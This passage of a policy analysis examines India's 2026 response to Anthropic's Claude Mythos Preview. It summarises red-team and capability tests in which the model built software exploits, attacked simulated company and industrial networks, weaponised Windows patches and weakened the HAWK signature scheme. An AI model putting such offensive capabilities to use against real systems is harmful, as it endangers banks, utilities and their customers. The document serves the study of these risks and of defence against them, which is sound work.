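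This reply works well for slow questions, such as how a bank should explain an automated loan decision, because the AIGEG can consult the RBI for months before issuing a guideline. It works less well for a sudden threat to banks, when the regulator needs information immediately and may have to act the same day. The memorandum requires coordination but sets up no channel for it, not even a schedule of meetings. The design is therefore much better suited to the long-term questions about jobs and deployment that make up a third of the AIGEG's list than to Mythos.

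### The position on legislation in December 2025

The people who would lead the two bodies had given their views on an AI law four months earlier. On 16 December 2025 Krishnan told an industry meeting that he was inclined to avoid any new law or regulation "unless you absolutely have to". The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025) reports that he thought data protection and intellectual property law already covered many of the issues. He named finance among the sectors where AI could make people more productive, and did not describe it as at risk.

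Three days later Jitin Prasada, the minister of state who became the AIGEG's vice-chair, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not yet need a general AI law. This repeated the position in the guidelines, and he said it was in line with the government's overall approach. According to the Press Information Bureau release, he added that the guidelines created no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits or oversight bodies. The AIGEG is consistent with that statement because it has no statutory basis.

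In January, the Economic Survey similarly favoured oversight through existing sectoral regulators "rather than through a single omnibus AI law". But it called for the government to write binding obligations for AI firms into law in the medium term, with heavier duties for larger firms and riskier uses.

None of these statements permanently ruled out a law. Prasada's applied only "at this stage", and Krishnan warned that the government would not stand by if AI caused harm. So the official who told Mint that the government had never promised to keep its stance was right. Vaishnaw later called for a new law, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*. But the April memoranda still reflect the December position, because they task the AIGEG with studying amendments and don't task either body with drafting a new act.

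### Why silence about Mythos proves little

Memoranda of this kind list a body's members and duties. They rarely state why a ministry acted when it did, and an Indian official would have had little reason to name an American company in one.

The absence of Mythos from the memoranda does not show that officials were unaware of the model or unconcerned about it. The memoranda also do not mention Grok, X or deepfakes, although MeitY had clashed with X over Grok's sexually explicit images only three months earlier, and the guidelines had asked the governance group and the TPEC to review the rules on deepfakes.

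The evidence that the ministry copied the tasks is much stronger, because it does not depend on what was left unmentioned. Whatever officials thought about Mythos on 13 April, they gave the two bodies the same work that the government had proposed before the model was announced. Mythos could still have affected the date, the choice of chair or the security seat. An Indian ministry's file normally includes officials' notes proposing and discussing an order before it goes to the minister. Those notes would show when the drafts reached Vaishnaw and whether anyone had mentioned Mythos by then.

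## What tests of Mythos showed

The official who told Mint that a model like Mythos could endanger finance and energy did not cite a test. Anthropic published detailed test results in April, as did the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Neither reported testing the model on a bank's systems. AISI tested it on a simulated industrial network, where it failed in April, but a newer version succeeded in May.

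Anthropic reported its results in the technical post by Carlini and colleagues and in its *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety. AISI reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Most comparisons are with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos.

| Tester | Task | Mythos | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits | 181 successes | Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts |
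| Anthropic | Crash or take over about 1,000 open-source projects | 595 lesser crashes, 10 complete takeovers | Opus 4.6: about 250 to 275 lesser crashes, no takeovers |
| Anthropic | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a short description (CyberGym) | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% |
| AISI | Solve expert-level hacking puzzles | 73% | No model could solve any before April 2025 |
| AISI | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Opus 4.6: never completed, 16 steps on average |
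| AISI | Complete an attack on a simulated industrial network | Failed | No earlier model had succeeded |

### Anthropic's own tests

The Firefox result in the table comes from a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in an old version of the browser, with five tries at each. To succeed, Mythos had to read a secret file and copy it, which code on a web page should never be able to do. If the 181 successes came from these 250 trials, Mythos succeeded about 72% of the time.

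But the test left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser, and almost all of Mythos's 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos still beat the older models. In all, it exploited four distinct flaws, a real advance over Opus 4.6, which could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The open-source test is better evidence of breadth. Each model had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single third-tier crash. Mythos reached the top tier, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

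A model can do well on known flaws because its training data described them. Carlini and colleagues therefore also had Mythos look for zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in real software. They gave it the source code in an isolated environment and a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave full control of a server, with no human help after the first request. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

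Outsiders could not easily check some of these findings. Anthropic's figure of thousands of serious vulnerabilities was partly an extrapolation, because human experts had reviewed only 198 of the reports. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those cases. Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws without helping attackers, so it published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. It can use these later to prove that it had the reports in April, and they reveal nothing about the contents.

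Mythos failed to build a working remote attack on the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's several layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It could take over a Linux machine only from an ordinary user's account on that machine, which an attacker would first have to get some other way.

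### The UK institute's simulated networks

A real attack combines many skills, but AISI's puzzles test one at a time. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The attacker starts without passwords and has to steal data from a protected database, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.

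Anthropic's system card describes very similar results from unnamed outside testers, including a first success on a company network and a failure on an industrial one. These testers were probably AISI, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence. The system card gives a lower estimate of the time a human would need, at over 10 hours.

The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

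Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation, is the test closest to the energy sector. It involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In April, there was therefore almost no evidence about whether Mythos could attack a power plant successfully.

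AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published weeks later in May, reports that a newer version of the same preview model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI noted that a model's abilities can jump like this without a new release. A government relying on the April evaluation would have had outdated information by the time its new committees were fully working.

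### The sceptics' case

Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had presented as new. He concluded that the expertise built into an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities matters more than the model inside it. His company, AISLE, runs such a system and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Fort isolated the code that contained the FreeBSD flaw and showed it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 US cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one model worked out the whole problem, and another worked out part of it.

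These models had an easier task than Mythos, which had to search an entire operating system to find the relevant code. Fort acknowledged this, and said his experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit such flaws on their own. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions. All six caught the flaw every time, but only one consistently judged the repaired code safe, and three called it vulnerable every time. A model that flags nearly all code will also flag real flaws, so the original result of eight out of eight was less impressive than it looked. Fort replied that this was why a good system around the model mattered.

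Some coverage went further than he did. The Decoder reported that small open models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had shown. Its headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, suggests that little was left of Anthropic's case.

The two sides disagree less than that headline implies. Carlini and colleagues had also written that Opus 4.6, which was already on general release, found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. They and Fort disagreed mainly about exploits. Fort asked his models to reason about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw but did not have them build and run an attack, and he accepted that Mythos might be unusually good at the inventive part of exploitation.

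Two harder tests in May supported Anthropic on this point. Cheng and colleagues reported results from ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built from 41 repaired flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos gained full control of the engine with 21 of them. No other model did so in the standard set-up, although one did so twice with its own specialised tools. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's developers checked the results. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, Mythos succeeded 157 times by the intended route and Opus 4.6 15 times. The basic version of that test switched off some security protections.

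Fort's results still matter for Indian policy. If cheap models could already help attackers find flaws, some of the danger existed before 7 April, as Vinayak Godse of the Data Security Council of India had suggested to Mint. The announcement of Mythos would then have both added to a problem that had been growing for months and alerted officials to it.

### Patches and cryptography

Later results showed dangers from the model that had received less attention in April. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied software flaws that the maker has fixed but many users have not yet patched. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the patch fixed. This used to be slow work for specialists, which gave users time to update.

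The Anthropic researchers gave Mythos 21 patches for the Windows kernel, without the source code. It built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model they tested built any. Mythos finished all eight before the first devices would have received the patches through Microsoft's managed update service, which typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices.

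This may matter more for energy than the zero-days. Xiao and colleagues noted that operators of industrial control systems are slow to install patches, because these systems often run on fixed maintenance schedules or on software that only the supplier can change. The researchers did not test any such system. But a utility that patches every few months would remain exposed long after a cheap exploit became possible, even if nobody found a zero-day in its equipment.

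The best-verified later result is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the attack in July. Online banking depends on digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography.

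The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, which the designers had provided as a practice target, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code could recover such a key in under four hours on a large server. The versions intended for real use remained impractical to break. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme on 29 July because the obvious repairs would have made it uncompetitive.

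The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) called the result very meaningful, but noted that Mythos had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before rather than inventing fundamentally new mathematics. The blog rated a second result, a faster attack on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher, much lower because the attack needs an impossible amount of data.

No bank was using HAWK, so its failure put none at risk. But the failure showed that Mythos could also find faults in the mathematical designs that programmers rely on. The model's April tests had concentrated on programmers' mistakes and had not found the limits of its abilities.

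### Who could use these abilities

In April, an attacker could not simply buy access to Mythos. Anthropic promised the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, up to $100 million in usage credits. It monitored their use for signs of attacks but did not block suspicious requests, since a defender testing its own systems may make much the same requests as an attacker. Anthropic chose to restrict access, though its safety policy did not require it to. Other developers were free to choose differently.

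Of the two sectors in Mint's report, finance was also better represented in the programme than energy. Anthropic's eleven named launch partners included one bank, JPMorganChase, but no power company or maker of industrial control systems. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that industrial suppliers were pressing for access, arguing that the first round had left out a part of critical infrastructure that hackers often target. The same closed list was also an obstacle to India's attempts to get access to the model.

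Defenders had only a short head start. By 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10, the same as Mythos's score in April. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) stressed that anyone could use the OpenAI model. The two models are comparable at moving through an undefended network, but The Last Ones does not measure the search for unknown flaws, so it cannot support the title's claim about finding vulnerabilities.

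In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to be widely available within six to twelve months. Anthropic released its own later versions to more people in stages. Mythos 5, an update of the preview model, was one of five models tested on 191 code-breaking tasks that researchers released in July. According to The Hacker News, the five broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. In October, a programme opened Mythos 5.1 to security professionals, with three levels of access and fewer automatic blocks on their requests. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members to a level called Specialized Access.

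### From a software flaw to a failed bank or power grid

To harm a bank or a grid with a model like Mythos, an attacker would normally need to complete four steps. The first is to find a flaw in software the victim uses, and the second is to turn it into a working exploit. The third is to get into the victim's network and move through it without being stopped, and the fourth is to steal money, halt payments or cut off power.

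| Step | Tests in April | Later tests | Financial or industrial systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Yes, in widely used software | Yes | Smart contracts |
| Build an exploit | Yes, some with defences removed | Yes, against more defences | Smart contracts |
| Get through a defended network | No, only undefended simulations | No, only undefended simulations | Cooling Tower, completed in May |
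| Cause harm | Theft of simulated data | Simulated theft of money, and completion of Cooling Tower | No real bank or grid |

The evidence for the first step applies fairly well to banks and power companies, because they use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. It applies less well to software a bank has written for itself. Mythos can find flaws without the source code, but it needs a copy of the program, and outsiders rarely have one for a bank's internal systems.

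Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money automatically, are the closest thing to financial software in the published tests. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos had exploited all 12 contracts in a simulation, for a theoretical gain of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. However, a smart contract's code is usually public, and a successful attack gives the attacker the money directly. A thief inside a bank's network would still have to get a false payment past the bank's checks, then move the money before anyone could reverse the transfer.

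Getting through a defended network is the least tested step. A small lender with old software and no one watching its network might resemble the simulated network in The Last Ones, but a large bank with a full-time security team would not. The simulation also starts with the attacker already inside the network, and getting in can be difficult in a real attack. AISI said it would add active defences to future tests, but in May it still could not say how these abilities would carry over to defended systems.

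An attacker who wanted only to disrupt a bank's services might not need to get inside its network. The OpenBSD flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it, and companies use OpenBSD in firewalls. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the risk of a few hours of disruption than for the risk of a large theft or a blackout.

### The official's claim

The official told Mint only that such a model "can" put critical sectors at risk, and the April tests support that claim. They showed that Mythos could find serious flaws in software that every sector depends on, and could often turn them into working attacks at low cost. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government energy laboratory, also took the announcement seriously, arguing that defenders were nearing the limit of what they could achieve by trying to outpace attackers.

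The tests did not show how likely an attack was or how much damage it would do. Concluding in April that an Indian bank was in danger meant assuming that attackers would soon get Mythos or something like it, and that the bank's defences would not stop them. The release of GPT-5.5 soon made the first assumption much more plausible, but no published test has settled whether the defences would stop such an attack.

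In April, the public evidence supported the official's finance example better than the energy one. A bank's office network has much in common with the simulated company network that Mythos defeated, whereas Mythos had failed the only industrial test. The official may have had private information about energy, or may have repeated the mention of power grids in Anthropic's announcement. The May results gave the energy example more support than the public evidence had when the official spoke.

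The case for a new AI law based on these results is weaker. In response to its findings, AISI recommended installing security updates promptly, strictly controlling who can use a system, and keeping thorough records. Carlini and colleagues also urged companies to install patches faster. India could require banks and power companies to do all of this under its existing sector rules.

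## How word of the model reached the Indian government

AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos on 13 April 2026, the day MeitY issued the memoranda founding the AIGEG and the TPEC. The date comes from *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a policy brief from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank. Any Indian official who took Mythos into account before that day had little information about it beyond Anthropic's own description.

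Much more information about the model was available ten days later, when ministers met the banks. By then officials could have heard of it from Anthropic, foreign governments, the press or Indian companies that wanted to use it.

### The first two weeks

Anthropic's technical post and system card were public from 7 April, and Indian coverage drew on them directly. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* quoted the company's prediction that defenders would win in the long run but that "the transitional period will be fraught". ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) relayed an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned senior American officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. There is no sign that India got a similar briefing in advance.

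Foreign governments reacted before India did. On 15 April the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told organisations in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that such models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours. The agency saw no current signs of misuse, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Paul (2026) noted in *India raises concerns on threats posed by Anthropic's Mythos* that American and British authorities met with banks days before Indian authorities did. These meetings would have given India's finance ministry a reason to act even if nobody there had read Anthropic's papers.

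On 17 April, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that the Indian financial technology companies One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked to test the model on their own systems. One97's chief executive, Vijay Shekhar Sharma, described an urgent call to find out when Anthropic would draw up a second list of companies. Anthropic asked what One97 would do with Mythos, according to Mobile World Live's *India fintechs scramble for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

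On 21 April Bloomberg reported, in a story summarised by The Next Web, that outsiders had been using the restricted model since launch day. Members of a private Discord group had apparently guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) added that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of effects beyond the contractor's systems.

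This report alarmed Indian officials, according to Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026), a summary of an Indian Express article. The alarm was reasonable because the breach weakened the assumption that only vetted defenders could use Mythos, though it revealed nothing new about what the model could do. If hobbyists could get in by guessing an address, a hostile government might too.

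The same summary cited AISI's results on hacking puzzles, so the British findings had reached the Indian press by 24 April at the latest.

Indian officials were therefore hearing about Mythos from many sources, but nearly all of the technical evidence came from Anthropic and AISI. The Singaporean agency's use of the word "reportedly" suggests that it was also passing on other people's findings. An official who heard the same warning from a newspaper, a foreign regulator and a worried bank might have mistaken one original claim for three independent confirmations.

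### What India asked Anthropic

According to Vision IAS, the government was in talks with Anthropic's American leadership by 24 April and had contacted India's foreign ministry. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's secretary, confirmed the talks at a conference in Chennai on 28 April. He called the link between AI and cybersecurity a "very real threat", according to Ease My Prep's *Govt in Talks with Anthropic Over AI Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hindu.

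Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on reporting by the news site Moneycontrol. Anthropic's India team held virtual meetings with the finance ministry, MeitY and CERT-In. Officials asked how mature the model was, how large the threat was and what safeguards it needed. An unnamed source said the government had first wanted to know whether the claims "reflected a genuine technological leap or were being overstated". The source added that the meetings "were not about policy formulation".

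That remark is evidence against the idea that Mythos was driving AI policy in April, although it describes only these meetings. It also shows that officials were more sceptical in private than in public. They had asked the right question, but Anthropic was a poor choice to answer it because, although it had the best information, it also had a product to sell.

India requested access to Mythos and asked Anthropic to host its models in India. A bank that uses a model to search its software for flaws may have to send its code to the developer's servers, and the results amount to a list of the bank's weaknesses. Officials wanted local hosting because they did not want such a list under foreign jurisdiction. But local hosting would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using a similar model against the bank.

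Business Today's account does not include Anthropic's answer on hosting. Anthropic gave a few Indian organisations access in June, nearly two months after the announcement.

The date of the first contact matters for the April decisions, but the evidence for it is imprecise. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which relayed the Economic Times on 4 June, mentioned an earlier report that MeitY had been talking to the US administration for "nearly two months". Counting back from early June puts the start in the first half of April, possibly before the 13th, but the phrase is too vague to distinguish the 10th from the 20th. A request for access to the model also would not show that the government founded a committee because of it.

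The industry body Nasscom, which has a seat on the TPEC, was another channel. By 29 April it had asked Anthropic to include Indian companies in Project Glasswing, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. The Data Security Council of India, also represented on the committee, was warning in the press about models like Mythos. Both bodies could brief the government directly. However, their members stood to gain from access to Mythos, and their case for access grew stronger if the model looked more dangerous.

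### CERT-In's advisories

CERT-In published a high-severity warning on 26 April, nineteen days after Anthropic's announcement and eleven after Singapore's advisory. It covered frontier models "such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5", according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. ThePrint reported that CERT-In told organisations to assume attackers could exploit any newly disclosed critical flaw in widely used software within hours, and to install critical patches within 24 hours of release.

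CERT-In did not have access to Mythos in April, so it based the precautions in its advisory on what others had found, not on its own tests of the model. The precautions were still sound. They were much the same as those AISI and Anthropic had recommended, and they also protect against human attackers.

The advisory had some force although it was not law. Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) explained that it lacked the statutory weight of CERT-In's directions of April 2022, but that the agency had previously asked organisations to show that they followed its advisories. The law firm concluded that the advisory set a new standard of care. A company that ignored it would struggle to argue after a breach that it had not been warned.

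A month later CERT-In issued its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), a 38-page guide. It listed finance and energy among the vital sectors that "may face elevated exposure", along with government, telecommunications, healthcare, transport and manufacturing. This put on record a concern about energy that Mint's unnamed official had raised in a single word. The guide gave only a general reason, which was that these sectors increasingly depend on connected systems, including the computers that run physical equipment. Its chapter on threats named no model and cited no test, and also covered phishing, deepfake fraud and attacks on AI systems themselves. By late May CERT-In was treating AI-assisted hacking as a broad problem, of which Mythos was one example.

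### Who in India could use Mythos

| Date in 2026 | Indian access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | No Indian organisation among the named partners |
| 2–3 June | A single-digit number of Indian organisations admitted to Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | Anthropic shuts off Mythos 5 for all customers after a US order |
| Late June and early July | Mythos 5 returns, but only for the original Glasswing partners |
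| 13 July | CERT-In still without access and rehearsing with other models |
| 3 November | IT ministry sources say CERT-In has access |

On 27 May Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among companies checking sensitive financial and government software for weaknesses that Mythos might exploit. Infosys wanted to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software. The two companies were probably testing with tools other than Mythos, since officials told the Economic Times a week later that India's major IT services companies were not on the model's access list.

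Indian organisations first got access when Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. MyInd reported that the Indian members came from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance. Every member had to meet strict security standards, and Anthropic asked members not to discuss the details for a few days. The expansion was also meant to bring in power and water companies worldwide, but officials did not list energy among the Indian sectors.

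It is less clear whether the government itself got the model in June. MyInd said it would get access through selected public sector entities, possibly including CERT-In. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) said government agencies already had it. In July, Aryan's *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (2026) reported that Indian agencies had "briefly accessed" Anthropic's latest models before the US stopped them. If so, they had at most about ten days, which is little time for a serious evaluation.

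CERT-In meanwhile set up a "war room", an isolated environment where staff used other AI models to find and fix software flaws. Krishnan called it a "dry run" for when Mythos became available, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS.

Krishnan also estimated how the substitutes compared with Mythos, but two accounts of the same event reported his figure differently. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) quoted him as saying that the other models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (Prokerala, 2026) gave 60–70% as the share of the testing that existing models could carry out. Neither report included a measurement to support the figure.

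The published tests suggest that the accuracy of Krishnan's estimate depends on the task. Anthropic's previous best model came fairly close to Mythos at reproducing known flaws but was far behind at building exploits. The estimate is believable for finding and fixing flaws, which was the war room's job, but it could be badly wrong as a measure of how dangerous Mythos was compared with other models.

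CERT-In obtained access almost seven months after the announcement and proceeded cautiously. Ministry sources said the agency would "slowly route anything we want to test", because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that the agency was starting with limited data in an isolated environment. The caution makes sense, since CERT-In would be exposing the weak points of Indian systems to a foreign company's model. Nothing it learned from using Mythos after November could have informed the policy decisions of April or the ministers' calls for a law that summer.

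### The American order and the fear of dependence

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable 5, a related model it had just launched. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company complied by shutting both models off for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

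The department revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described restrictions on both models as lifted, whereas Gupta wrote that Washington had kept them on Mythos 5. Both accounts may be partly right, since the formal order could have ended while Anthropic and Washington still limited Mythos 5 to the original partners. Either way, Krishnan was still describing American export controls as a hurdle for India on 13 July.

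India had more at stake than a security tool. It was Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates cited by Gupta. In talks in Washington in late June, Indian officials warned that the US might cut off advanced models after Indian services came to depend on them, according to Anand Patel's *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (2026). Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout* reported that the American official Jacob Helberg promised only a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

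Gupta found that officials now cared less about obtaining one foreign model than about building India's own ability to evaluate, deploy and secure AI. Krishnan was urging departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer at the firm Trilegal, wanted India to demand the treatment given to allies instead of accepting "discretionary access".

The worry about dependence predated the order. In the spring, Kazim Rizvi, founder of the think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that India's exclusion from Glasswing was "a security and sovereignty concern". The request for local hosting also came before June. The worry grew in June because the shutdown showed that a decision in Washington could take away ordinary commercial access overnight.

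Concern about attacks also persisted. In early July, Aryan's sources said officials were planning a central command under MeitY because they expected the time available to respond to AI-enabled attacks to shrink drastically within months. By then the discussion also covered dependence on American companies, and reducing that dependence can conflict with preventing attacks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make India less dependent, but Takshashila Institution pointed out that attackers can run the same models without safeguards.

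The American restrictions cannot have started India's move towards an AI law, because Nadkarni recorded that Vaishnaw called for a new law on 11 June, the day before the order. Some commentators later credited the restrictions with the move. *India's AI Reckoning* (Jain and Tiwari, 2026) listed them among the shocks that had shattered the government's confidence in light regulation.

### Could India have tested the model itself?

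The government had set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute to work on safety testing, standards and evaluation, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). There is no sign that the institute tested or had access to Mythos. Takshashila Institution judged in May that the government lacked the in-house expertise to assess such threats alone, and proposed a task force that would bring in AI researchers and private companies.

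Opinion was still unfavourable in the autumn. In September, Chetan Mangalwedhe, an executive at TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that independent testing was needed more urgently than another set of principles. On 1 October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued as if the existing institute did not count.

The war room did not fill this gap, because CERT-In was using AI models to test software and find where Indian systems were weak, while AISI had tested the model itself to find out what an attacker could do with it. Testing a model this way requires access to it, simulated networks to attack, and people who can tell a real exploit from a plausible-looking one. AISI had spent years developing the ability to do this.

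Even without Mythos, an Indian institute could have run publicly available models in April on copies of Indian banking or power-sector software, much as Stanislav Fort ran cheap models on the flaws Anthropic had described. This would have given the government some evidence about Indian systems, which neither Anthropic nor AISI had examined. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told Business Standard that evaluations for India must also cover local languages, caste and religion. That is a strong argument for domestic testing of chatbots and loan systems, but it has little bearing on hacking.

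### Acting on other people's evidence

Officials relied almost entirely on second-hand evidence in April. According to Outlook Business, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the threat "unprecedented" but acknowledged that Mythos was something "about which not much is known", and said MeitY was consulting companies and governments abroad. It is hard to rank a threat above all earlier ones while knowing little about it.

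The argument for acting at once was that time was short. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos soon, and the Bloomberg report suggested that Anthropic's own restrictions were leaky. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group quoted by ThePrint, put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation at under a day in 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2019. On those figures, Indian banks and government departments were patching too slowly whether or not Anthropic had exaggerated, so even an inflated warning would have prompted useful action.

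The case for waiting began with doubts about Anthropic, the source of the claims. Takshashila Institution, which otherwise took Mythos very seriously, suspected that Anthropic might be engaging in "fear-based marketing", since customers shut out of the first release would later pay more. Hasty action also carries risks, because a bank that installs every critical patch within 24 hours has less time to check that the patch will not break its payment systems. AISI's mixed results in April had also shown that independent tests could find the claims overstated or understated.

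The case for holding the bank meeting and issuing the CERT-In advisory was stronger. AISI had published its results by then, so the government had one independent assessment. Both steps required few resources and were easy to revise, and waiting for India's own tests would have delayed them until at least November.

A new AI law is different because it is slow to write and hard to undo, and a few months' delay would have done little harm. Officials considering one needed to know which Indian systems a model like Mythos could break into, and whether they could use existing rules to make the owners fix those systems. They could not learn this from Anthropic's papers or AISI's simulations.

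## The response in finance and energy

Existing rules gave the government more authority over banks than over power companies. The RBI supervises every bank and can issue binding orders. In the power sector, the main cybersecurity rules were guidelines that officials were still trying to make enforceable in March 2026. By the end of July the RBI had sent banks an advisory on AI-assisted attacks, told their boards to approve an assessment of the gaps in their defences, and issued new cybersecurity directions. There is much less evidence on energy, and most of it predates Mythos.

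### What Parliament heard before Mythos

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented its report on AI on 30 March, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. The report reproduces what ministries told the committee in written replies and at hearings from January 2025 onwards. This makes it a good record of what finance and power officials thought about AI and hacking before they had heard of Mythos.

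The finance chapter listed cybersecurity as one worry among several. Banks were coming to depend on the same suppliers and on similar AI models, which could make them fail together. Attackers could use AI to make their methods "more effective and difficult to counter". But most of the detail was about fraud. The Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, described five ways criminals might use AI, none of which involved finding flaws in a bank's software. They were automating transactions, taking over accounts, faking identities, manipulating cryptocurrency and inventing shell companies.

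The committee also asked MeitY how it would keep banks secure as people used AI to destabilise the financial system. MeitY replied that AI was already "enabling attackers to exploit vulnerabilities faster and more efficiently". The government therefore already knew that AI could speed up hacking, which is broadly the danger that Mythos later posed.

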